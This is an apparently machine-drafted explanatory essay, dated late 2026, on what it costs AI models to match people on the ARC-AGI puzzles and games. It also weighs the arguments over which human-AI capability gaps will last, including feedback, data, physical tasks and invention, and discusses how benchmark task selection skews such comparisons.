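Playground also tracked the share of tasks in five benchmarks that the best system could complete in at least four out of five attempts. This share rose from a quarter to 43% within three months, after rising only eight percentage points in the whole year before. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are still slow. In RoboColiseum's instruction-following tasks, the full system took about 32 minutes on average. When the testers removed feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, the average time rose to 58 minutes and the success rate fell from 90% to 80%.

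## What does it cost a model to match a person on one task?

When a model first matched people on an ARC-AGI test, running it cost several times as much as paying a person. The same result then became much cheaper, often within months. By late 2026, models could solve most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and even the public ARC-AGI-3 games, for less than the ARC Prize Foundation had paid its human testers. On the hidden games, the best documented run still cost about ten times as much as paying a person.

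### From tokens to dollars

Cost per task is the total bill for running a model on a test, divided by the number of tasks. The bill depends on how much the model reads and writes. When a model plays a game, most of what it reads before each move is the same history it read before the last one. Companies charge much less for this repeated text, called cached input, because they can reuse earlier work. Output costs the most, and it includes any hidden reasoning. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) gives this formula:

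C = [p_in × (I − H) + p_cache × H + p_out × O] / 1,000,000

I is the number of input tokens, H the number of those that are cached, and O the number of output tokens. Each p is a price in dollars per million tokens. In late August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4 for new input, $0.40 for cached input and $20 for output.

Suppose Sol reads 100,000 tokens before a move, 95,000 of them cached, and then writes 2,000. The new input costs 2 cents, the cached input 3.8 cents and the output 4 cents, for a total of 9.8 cents. Without the cache, the same move would cost 44 cents. Storing text in the cache can cost extra, and Fox and colleagues count each token that a Claude model stores as two ordinary input tokens.

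Cost per task includes the tasks that the model fails. A system that costs $1 per puzzle and solves half of them costs $2 per solved puzzle, which is the fairer figure to compare with a person's pay.

### Why a price isn't a measure of computation

A company can change its prices without changing the model. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put the model's cost at $1.99 per task on a general test of ability, with a 50% launch discount. The same work would cost $3.98 at the standard price. A model can also use more tokens and still cost less. Argon used 62,000 output tokens per task and GPT-6 Astra used 27,000, but at the discounted price Argon cost 60% as much as Astra.

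The differences were even larger on another test of abstract reasoning, *ARCANA* (2026), which also reports what people cost.

| Solver | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 571,000 | $11.84 |
| People | — | $6.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 475,000 | $4.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 169,000 | $1.40 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2,460,000 | $1.16 |

Grok used over four times as many tokens as GPT-5.2 but cost a tenth as much. Neither price nor token count is a reliable measure of computation. A large model does more computation per token than a small one, and the price covers chips, buildings, staff and profit as well as energy.

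Cost per task also excludes the cost of training. Vakde considers it misleading, for this reason, to put language models on the same chart as small systems that do nearly all their learning during the test. People's pay likewise excludes the cost of raising and educating them, so the comparison is between the price of using a trained model and the price of hiring an educated adult.

### Three prices for the same o3 run

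The preview of o3 had no official price when ARC Prize tested it in December 2024, so ARC Prize had to guess the price. On 100 puzzles, o3 used 33.5 million tokens at the lower setting, with six samples per puzzle, and 5.7 billion at the higher setting, with 1,024 samples per puzzle.

At first, ARC Prize published a cost only for the lower setting. Willison multiplied its figure of $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles by 172, because the higher setting reportedly used 172 times as much computation, and got about $1.15 million. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* gives the Foundation's early estimate for the semi-private puzzles as about $3,400 each.

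In March 2025, the Foundation raised its estimates tenfold. Toby Ord (2025), a researcher at Oxford University, explained that the earlier estimates were based on a price one-tenth of what OpenAI charged for o1-pro, a weaker model. The Foundation therefore used o1-pro's price until it could learn o3's. In December 2025, it switched to the lower price of another related model, o3-pro. The first two token prices in this table were calculated from the totals ARC Prize published.

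| Estimate from | Assumed price per million tokens | Per puzzle, 6 samples | Per puzzle, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | about $20 | about $3,400 |
| March 2025 | about $600 | about $200 | about $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

Ord and Sherwood News gave the highest figure as about $30,000. The run and its token count never changed. ARC Prize's table still seems to mix two of the prices. It lists one run on the public puzzles at $167 per puzzle, which matches the o1-pro price, but at $80 per million tokens the figure would be about $22.

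Ord drew two conclusions from the March estimate. The first was that o3 barely improved on the trend set by o1, because its higher score came from spending more. The later cut from $200 to $27 considerably weakens this argument. The second was that the higher setting was a preposterous way to solve a puzzle. At that setting, o3 wrote about 43 million words per puzzle, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, while Ord's ten-year-old could solve such puzzles in about four minutes. This objection doesn't depend on the price, because it is about the amount of text.

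### Similar puzzle scores for less

The table shows how the cost of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 scores changed after o3. The systems by Berman, Pang and Poetiq are refinement loops built around other companies' models. Some results come from public puzzles or slightly different testing rules, so small differences mean little.

| Test | System | Year | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Berman's system | 2024 | 53.6% | about $29 |
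| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, 6 samples | 2024 | 75.7% | $27 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Pang's system | 2025 | 77.1% | about $2.56 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 4.8, low setting | 2026 | 88.0% | $0.67 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC, competition winner | 2025 | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
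| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 2025 | 54% | $31 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.8, high setting | 2026 | 72.1% | $2.74 |

The price of scoring about 88% on ARC-AGI-1 fell from $4,560 per puzzle to 67 cents, or by a factor of 6,800, in about a year and a half. This exaggerates the progress because the first price is for o3's higher setting, which cost 170 times as much as the lower one for 12 more points. The lower setting is a better starting point. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a system that is about as accurate as Pang's and costs 25 cents per puzzle, roughly a hundredth of what o3's lower setting cost for a similar score.

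Lower scores also became cheaper to achieve. In 2025, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's o4-mini solved 21% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for about five cents each, while o1-pro had needed about $11 for a comparable result. *Reasoning for a tenth of a cent*, from the newsletter Generative AI, reports that a 150-million-parameter model called BDH-CQ has since scored 29.5% for $0.0007 per puzzle, according to the company that made it. The newsletter says GPT-5.6 Luna scored slightly higher at 11 times the cost, even after a recent 80% price cut by OpenAI. A cut of that size makes each puzzle five times cheaper without changing how the model solves it.

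On ARC-AGI-2, the first scores above the average person's were expensive. ARC Prize (2025) notes that Poetiq's software would cost about $60 per puzzle with Claude Opus 4.5 instead of Gemini. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes another system, which scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle when the next-best entry had 54.2%. Part of that cost was probably wasted. When the developers ran the system themselves on the public puzzles, 84% of its requests to GPT-5.2 failed because of rate limits, timeouts and server errors. That run cost $19.69 per puzzle, and the official run may have had even more failures.

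Claude Opus 4.8 later got almost the same score for $2.74 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize, or $3.80 per solved puzzle. That is less than the $5 bonus that human testers earned for each solution, and the testers were also paid a fee for attending. On ARC-AGI-1, Opus 4.8 at its low setting cost about an eighth of the roughly $5 that ARC Prize paid people per puzzle. Online workers in the study by LeGris and colleagues were paid less, at $10 for about five puzzles, but that is still about three times what Opus 4.8 cost per puzzle.

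### GPT-6 Astra and a person in the same kind of game

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for the 55 semi-private games, or about $342 per game. Its best run in the Standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 per game, and scored much lower.

ARC Prize paid human testers $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or about $12.78 per attempt before bonuses. On the public games, people finished 42% of their plays, so one solved game takes about 2.4 attempts and costs about $30. The $5 bonus brings the total to roughly $35, about a tenth of what Astra's best run cost.

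The human success rate in this estimate comes from the public games, while Astra's cost comes from the semi-private ones. If the semi-private games are harder for people, the human cost per solved game would be higher than estimated. But the Foundation accepted a game only if at least two of about ten testers finished it. At a 20% success rate, a person would cost about $69 per solved game, a fifth of Astra's cost. A person would cost as much as Astra only if the rate fell below 4%.

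ARC Prize also estimated what the human brain's energy would cost as electricity. A brain uses about 20 watts, so a 90-minute session takes 0.03 kilowatt-hours. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, that is 0.6 cents per session, or 0.067 cents per attempted game. ARC Prize considers this a closer comparison with AI than the testers' pay, which mostly covers their time and willingness to take part.

Astra's $342 is a retail price, and ARC Prize gives no figure for the electricity Astra used. Dividing $342 by 0.067 cents gives about 500,000, but this ratio compares everything a customer pays for with only the electricity on the human side, so it doesn't measure how much more energy the model used.

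### When more reasoning makes a game cheaper

A model that reasons for longer writes more tokens, so we might expect it to cost more. Astra's runs mostly showed the opposite.

| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter score | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
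| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the Provider Adapter, every increase in reasoning lowered the cost. In the Standard results, the cost did not fall with every increase, but the maximum setting was still the cheapest.

ARC Prize doesn't explain the pattern. The likely reason is that a model has to reread the game's history before every move, so taking fewer moves reduces the cost of rereading. In the earlier example with GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, reading the history costs 5.8 cents per move. A model that writes 1,000 tokens per move and needs 600 moves would cost about $47, while one that writes 4,000 tokens per move but needs only 250 moves would cost about $35.

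Failing can also be expensive, because every useless move costs money. Running Claude Opus 4.8 on the semi-private games cost about $10,000, and it scored 1.5%. But a model that gets stuck early doesn't reach the later levels, so they add nothing to its cost. This may be why Astra's low setting, which scored much lower than its medium setting in the Standard harness, also cost less.

More reasoning usually costs more on the grid puzzles, where it can't save money by reducing the number of moves. On ARC-AGI-1, raising Opus 4.8's reasoning setting from low to maximum increased its cost from $0.67 to $2.33 per puzzle and its score from 88.0% to 92.5%.

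### The public games for about a dollar each

The price of solving the public ARC-AGI-3 games fell even faster than the price of solving the puzzles. In July 2026, Lehmann and colleagues spent about $2,986 to complete all 25 games with Claude Opus 5, or $119 per game. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol completed them for about $31 with an updated version of the software used in July. Over three runs, it averaged $35 for all 25 games, or $1.40 per game, and got a perfect score each time. Paying a person costs about $35 for each game solved.

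Both the model and the software had changed. The July version consulted the model before every move. The new version lets the model submit a series of moves at once and have the software stop if the game doesn't respond as predicted. It also makes better use of cached text. Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $160 with the new version, so moving to a newer Opus model and updating the software together cut the cost by a factor of about 19. Choosing GPT-6.2 Sol instead of Opus 5.5 accounts for most of the remaining reduction.

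The study also shows that spending more can reduce the number of moves a model makes. Under one policy, the software had the model repair its program of the game whenever a prediction failed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, this raised the average cost from $62 to $335 and reduced the number of moves by 7%. Astra scored 100% with or without this policy.

These prices come from public games and from software that its developers had improved by studying earlier runs, so they don't show what the hidden games would cost. A rough estimate is possible for GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 96.37% on the semi-private games at the end of September. On Artificial Analysis's own test, Sol cost less than a quarter as much as Astra. If the same ratio held for the games, Sol would cost about $80 per game, a little over twice as much as a person.

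### Systems that cost a few cents or less

Some small systems are far cheaper than any of these, though most also score much lower. Vakde's network solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles for 67 cents, including training, which was the price of renting a consumer graphics card for an hour and a half. That is less than a fifth of a cent for each of the 400 puzzles.

Vakde no longer advertises the cost per puzzle because the network trains on all the puzzles at once, so a fifth of a cent would not cover solving one puzzle alone. When Vakde trained the network on each puzzle separately, its score fell to 20%. A person taking the test can also learn a little from one puzzle to the next, but doesn't need to see the whole test before starting.

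AlexNot, Case and Danger's program that searches for compact rules without a neural network, costs $0.000035 per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. The 2025 competition winner cost over 5,000 times as much and scored almost twice as high. Case and Danger report that people's median attempt takes 2.3 minutes, in which the brain would use about $0.00015 worth of electricity at ARC Prize's rates. But people solve about 60% of the puzzles and AlexNot solves 13%, so the cost per solved puzzle is about the same for both, roughly a fortieth of a cent. This comparison favors people, because AlexNot's figure is the full price of renting a processor, while theirs covers only energy.

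The offline competitions show that higher scores don't need a large budget either. ARC Prize says puzzle entries can use at most $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. If the same limit applied in 2026, the winning entry scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 for no more than about 42 cents per puzzle.

For the ARC-AGI-3 competition, Frieder's system ran for nine hours on one graphics card. At the hourly rate Vakde paid, that would cost about $4. The competition's card is probably more expensive, but even at ten times the rate the run would cost about $40, compared with $18,817 for Astra's. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on different hidden games. The estimates for its run exclude the cost of preparing the system for the format and of training the open model inside it.

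### Falling prices and expensive first solutions

The price of reaching a fixed level of performance has also fallen quickly on other tests. Epoch AI, a research group, studied six benchmarks and found that the price per token for a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. For matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions, the price fell by a factor of 40 per year. The data end in early 2025, and Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

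The price per token can fall while the cost of an answer rises, because reasoning models use many more tokens per answer. Studies that measure the cost of a correct answer find slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one in which this cost fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on the MATH 500 mathematics problems, but by a factor of 3.23 a year on the harder AIME 2024 problems.

These studies keep the task fixed, but AI companies keep moving on to harder ones. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord examined how costs change as models take on longer tasks. Ord used data from METR, which measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Ord divided the model's cost for a task of that length by the hours a person would need, to get an hourly rate comparable to a wage.

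People cost about $120 an hour on these tasks. o3 cost $40 an hour at its cheapest, but $350 an hour at the limit of its ability, on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Ord found that models capable of longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour, and called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, the first models able to do a longer task would be too expensive to use for it, and models' practical use would fall increasingly behind their measured ability.

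Ord acknowledged that the chart covered few models and that the prices for OpenAI's models were probably estimates based on the older o1, which could make them several times too high. The o3 preview shows how much such an estimate can matter. Ord's method may also overstate costs because it uses the spending limit needed to reach a given task length, though many tasks of that length finish well below the limit.

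gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) describes a reply to Ord's wider argument by Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain, who used results from FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, to argue that an expensive result doesn't stay expensive. The two positions are compatible, because the price of each solved task can fall quickly even if the newest achievement is always expensive, as it will be while companies keep attempting harder tasks.

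The ARC-AGI tests fit this combined picture, but they are only weak evidence that first solutions are getting more expensive relative to the cost of a person. On ARC-AGI-1, o3 cost about five times as much as a person when it first passed the average person, and on ARC-AGI-3, Astra cost about ten times as much. Two cases can't establish a trend, especially when the human and model costs are both rough estimates.

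There is better evidence that the high prices don't last. In December 2025, ARC Prize thought that matching people's efficiency on the first two tests would take new scientific ideas, not just better engineering. Within about half a year, Opus 4.8 was solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for less than the testers' bonus. On the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra's cost would have to fall about tenfold, from $342 to the human figure of $35. That would take about a year if the price fell ninefold annually, the slowest decline Epoch AI found, or about two years at the 3.23-fold annual decline measured on AIME 2024.

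## Why might some gaps last, and why might they close?

Falling prices help only with tasks that models can already do. Several well-known researchers argue that large language models will keep failing at some things people find easy, however much anyone spends on them. These researchers don't rule out that other kinds of AI could do these things, and some of them are building systems that they hope will.

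### Knowledge and checkable feedback

Chollet and colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation made a similar argument in January 2026, shortly before AI beat the games. They wrote that reasoning models could reliably automate a type of task under two conditions. The training data must cover the subject well enough, and the task must provide a signal that shows whether an answer is right. Programming meets both conditions because the web contains a lot of code and developers can run a program to see if it works. The paper cites AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and its perfect score in that year's ICPC, a programming contest.

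The signal matters because companies use it to train reasoning models. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. It is much harder to write a checker for, say, how well a manager settled a quarrel between two employees.

People, like AI models, reason better about familiar things, though they may need much less familiarity than a model does. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Most get it wrong when the cards show letters and numbers, but most get it right when the rule is about who may drink alcohol. The Foundation finds the models' dependence on knowledge strange because, in its view, human reasoning has no such limit, but this contrast seems too sharp.

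Even if the argument is correct, it implies slow progress more than permanent gaps. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper predicts that companies will extend AI from one field to the next, starting where they can gather data, build tools to check answers and earn back the cost. People would keep their lead in a field until someone found it worth the investment.

The events of 2026 fit the feedback condition better than the knowledge condition. Each ARC-AGI-3 level ends in a clear win, so the games provide feedback. Their designers deliberately made them unfamiliar, yet GPT-6 Astra learned them in fewer moves than people did. The knowledge condition holds only if Astra had practised on similar games, which is possible, or if a general grasp of objects and movement counts as enough knowledge.

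Mathematics meets both conditions, because models have read a great deal of it and the proof-checking language Lean can verify every step. After OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October, Gary Marcus wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that they could be a legitimate step towards AGI, or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data in a field where answers are easy to verify. He complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little about its training methods and failure rate for outsiders to tell which.

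The argument is also easy to defend after the fact, since almost any task that a model masters will turn out to have had some kind of feedback. To test it, someone would have to pick in advance a subject where answers are hard to check, then see whether models improve at it more slowly.

Chollet's view of language models has become more favourable. In 2024, before the o3 result, Chollet said that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". A TechRadar article from October 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), reprinted the remark and presented it as a critique of the industry's focus on these models. But by January 2026, Chollet's team already considered chain-of-thought reasoning as big an advance as the transformer, the network design behind all large language models. It still thought AGI would need new ideas, such as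 a way to separate reasoning from knowledge.

### Learning on the job

A language model's weights stay the same while it works, so whatever it learns on a task has to fit into its notes or the text it is reading. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that this was a huge obstacle to replacing human workers, who improve with practice. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written instructions to the next, who still couldn't play well however good the instructions were.

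In the games, AI systems achieved more with notes than this comparison suggests. Frieder's offline system learned about each game only through its files and working text, yet it did well on ARC-AGI-3 without even a learned strategy for exploring. GPT-6 Astra also had fixed weights when it passed the human baseline.

But a player can write down the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game in a few lines. A saxophonist's skill and a feel for how wet laundry moves are much harder to put into words. The argument is therefore strongest for physical skills and for jobs that take months to learn. Pokémon falls somewhere in between, since models could finish the game with notes, but wrong notes could mislead them for a long time.

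A model's weights are fixed only until its developer trains it again. Frieder's software records exactly what the model wrote during its runs and how probable each choice was, so developers can train on those runs later. Companies can do the same with the work their models do for customers, subject to privacy rules. The model then learns from experience, but in batches and from many users' tasks at once. This would suit a common task such as fixing software, but it wouldn't help much with the habits of one office.

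### How much data a learner needs

Yann LeCun, who helped develop the networks behind modern computer vision, argues that AI trained only on text will never reach human-level intelligence. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he compares the amount of text available with the amount of visual data a young child receives. Nearly all publicly available text comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, each of which takes about three bytes to store. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve delivers about 2 megabytes per second.

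| Learner | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Large language model | 20–30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes | 60–90 terabytes |
| Four-year-old, sight only | 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes | 115 terabytes |

LeCun rounds both totals to about 100 terabytes and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

Measured in words, models need far more data than people, which is the usual complaint about them. If a child hears 40 million words by the age of four, a model trained on 20 trillion tokens has read about 500,000 times as much. But the child has received at least as much data as the model when it is measured in bytes. LeCun's argument is therefore about the kind of data, and it implies that children learn things from watching the world that nobody has written down.

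The arithmetic probably overestimates how much a child learns by seeing. Most of what the eye sends to the brain barely changes from one moment to the next, and children who are born blind learn to reason well. Leading models also no longer learn from text alone, and LeCun acknowledges that they capture knowledge from images and video (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*).

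The complaint about words has better support. Vakde, who considers learning from few examples the most important problem in AI, points out that systems using neither a large language model nor large numbers of synthetic puzzles have still not solved ARC-AGI-1. Vakde's network solved fewer than half of the puzzles. Chollet and colleagues report that a 7-million-parameter network that repeatedly revises its answer did about as well, scoring 45%.

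However, a system can need a huge amount of data in training and very little afterwards. Astra was trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of years, but it needed fewer moves than people to learn a new game. Something similar may be true of people, if we count evolution as part of their training. A model's need for training data should therefore matter most where data is scarce, as in robotics, since the internet has no record of what people feel with their hands.

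### Driving, chores and the physical world

LeCun's main evidence comes from physical tasks. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that AI can prove theorems while robots still struggle with chores that a 10-year-old can do without training. IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that he also said a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

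LeCun attributes the gap to the fact that most of what happens in the real world is far less predictable than language. A model can learn to predict the next word, but it can't predict every ripple in a glass of water, and trying would waste effort. LeCun wants to build "world models", which would predict only how the important features of a situation change after an action. A robot could then compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. Moravec attributes the same gap to abilities that evolution gave people, and world models would also substitute for some of those.

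The comparison with driving is a little unfair, because a teenager has had about sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving before the first lesson, and a driverless car has to meet a stricter standard. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities, but only within approved areas. Still, the basic observation is sound. In the same month that language models were proving famous conjectures, none of them could put a single piece of laundry into a simulated washing machine.

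It is less clear that language models can't learn cause and effect. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra wrote programs that predicted what each action would do, then used them to plan. Those programs are a world model in LeCun's sense, though for a small world with exact rules. It is not yet known whether the same method can handle a world that no program describes exactly, or whether robots need the different kind of network that LeCun is developing. LeCun has a stake in the answer, since his company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion to develop that kind of network, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

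LeCun's public claims about language models now allow for their successes. In Seoul, LeCun said that current AI merely replays the knowledge humanity has accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. These two large exceptions are also the fields with the best automatic checkers, so LeCun and the Foundation roughly agree on where current AI's limits lie.

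### Inventing new ideas

The Foundation plans to launch its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027 and to focus it on what the Foundation calls the "invention gap", Faisal reports. The tasks will require new ideas, whereas ARC-AGI-3 requires players to discover rules that a designer has already put there. At the start of 2026, Chollet and colleagues still considered machines capable of efficient, "paradigm-shifting innovation" to be science fiction.

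Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, similarly argues that current models lack the intellectual leap that produces a really new idea, as Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« Les IA ne savent pas sauter »*. He thinks AI may need to experiment in simulated worlds and build physical intuition before it writes down a formula.

Mathematical results from 2026 are the obvious challenge to this view. De Toffoli and Duede list the main events in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI released a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Solutions to hundreds of other open questions followed in October, and on 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859.

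AI's progress in mathematics surprised even people who follow it closely. In June, the best model had solved six or seven of the ten research problems in a test called First Proof (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). On 19 November, a dinner guest asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away, and he advised against being sure of that. The next morning, news was out that Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised form of the hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

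Whether this counts as invention depends partly on how much the human contributed. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that Alpöge guided the models for months. Marcus argues that current AI could not have done it alone, and that the need for such a gifted guide shows that AGI has not arrived. The proof is about 250,000 pages long, and mathematicians have yet to draw general lessons from it.

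OpenAI's October results are harder to explain by human guidance. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, about 9%. It failed on most of them, but very few people could do as well on problems that had defeated specialists.

De Toffoli and Duede object instead that a real proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that these proofs give no such insight. They may well be right about what mathematics is for, but their argument doesn't show that people could find the proofs and AI could not.

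The Foundation instead distinguishes between working through a problem that someone has already formalised, which it credits AI with doing, and identifying the problem to begin with. Riemann had to notice a pattern and see that it mattered. On this view, proving the hypothesis was an extraordinary feat of search and reasoning, but Riemann and later mathematicians had supplied the question and most of the concepts. The distinction is reasonable but not very sharp, because long proofs often need new concepts.

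Answers to a test of invention are hard to score. If a program can recognise a good new idea, a company can use that program, or one like it, to train a model. If only human judges can recognise one, the test will be slow, expensive and open to dispute. One solution is to ask for something that people have already discovered. Case and Danger, who have sketched an extension of their symbolic program to ARC-AGI-4, had the program rediscover known equations in physics and biology from a few noisy measurements. It had not been trained on textbooks, so it had to work out the equations from the measurements, whereas a language model might recall them from its training data.

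Second, the ARC-AGI tests are supposed to be easy for ordinary people, and most people never come up with a scientific theory. If ARC-AGI-4 requires ideas of that kind, it will compare AI with a few exceptional people. To fit the series, it would have to test the small inventions people make every day, like using a coat hanger to get keys out of a drain. The 2026 proofs are little evidence of whether models are good at that.

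### How quickly the tests fell

One reason to expect the remaining gaps to close is that earlier ones closed quickly. In the table, near-saturation starts at 85%, the score that unlocked the Foundation's grand prize for the grid puzzles.

| Test | Launched | First listed score above 85% | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | December 2024, o3 preview | about 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | June 2026, Claude Fable 5 | about 15 months |
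| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026, GPT-6 Astra | just over 5 months |

The result in the last row depends on the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, no model had passed 85% by early December, more than eight months after the launch.

The shrinking times also don't prove that each new gap closes faster than the last, because the tests launched at very different dates and AI beat all three within 21 months. If the Foundation had released ARC-AGI-3 alongside the first test in late 2019, and models had developed in the same way, it would have lasted almost seven years. AI beat all three tests through a general improvement in reasoning, so the tests released shortly before that improvement lasted the shortest time. The table does show that the designers, who were trying to find tasks that would stay hard for AI, could no longer find any that lasted long.

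Developers were also trying harder. ARC Prize (2024) reported that at least seven well-funded startups had changed their priorities to work on ARC-AGI-1. The number of competing teams grew from 1,430 in 2024 to 8,466 across the two contests of 2026. A task that attracts no prize money or publicity might stay unsolved for much longer.

Software built around a model often becomes part of the product, which also helps close gaps. The Foundation expected this to happen to refinement loops, and the two memory features that tripled OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 score were already in the company's products. So a gap that only a specialised harness can close this year may close without one next year. But Chollet and colleagues expected the best scores on particular tasks to keep coming from specialised knowledge and checkers.

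AI may now be speeding up AI research. In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own progress in October, though its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, later called AI's help a major factor in recent gains.

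For METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks rather than puzzles. The tasks that the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled in length about every seven months since 2019, from tasks that took people a couple of seconds (GPT-2) to tasks that took them about 50 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

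A success rate of 50% is low for practical use, and most of the tasks came with automatic scoring. The researchers therefore rated the longer tasks for "messiness", which included factors such as unclear feedback and limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved about as fast on them as on the others. This is only weak evidence against the Foundation's argument about feedback, because even METR's messiest tasks were tidy compared with most jobs.

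### Tests chosen because models fail them

Both sides rely heavily on benchmark scores, but designers choose tasks that people can do and current models can't, so every new test starts with a large gap.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of task. People succeed at 900 of them and so does the best model, but their failures are unrelated.

| | Model succeeds | Model fails |
|---|---|---|
| People succeed | 810 | 90 |
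| People fail | 90 | 10 |

Neither is better overall. But a designer who looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI will find the 90 in the top right-hand corner, and on a test of those, people score 100% and the model scores 0%. That result is true of those tasks, but someone who reads only the headline might think AI is far behind in general. A test made from the 90 tasks in the opposite corner would be just as one-sided in the model's favor.

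A year later, a new model comes out. It also succeeds at 900 of the 1,000 tasks, but it fails a different 100, again at random. It will solve about 81 of the designer's 90 tasks, so the score rises from 0% to 90% although the new model is no better than the old one. Newspapers might report that a human advantage has ended, even though the new model fails about 81 other tasks that people can do.

Real models differ from this example because successive versions tend to share weaknesses and have clearly improved overall. The example shows only that neither a big gap at launch nor a rapid rise afterwards proves much about the other 910 tasks. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the test as a measure of the "residual gap", so treating the result as an average would be a mistake.

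Practical constraints also bias the choice of benchmark tasks. A good benchmark needs automatic scoring, a low price per run and tasks that a volunteer can finish in an hour or so. Looking after a sick relative or running a school meets none of these requirements. The tasks researchers can easily score are also the easiest for companies to train on, so rapid progress on benchmarks may be least informative about the tasks where gaps should last if the feedback argument is right.

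Forecasting contests avoid part of the problem. Organizers don't choose questions for being hard for models, and the answers can't leak because the events haven't happened yet. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson reports that people led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but 20 points a year before that.

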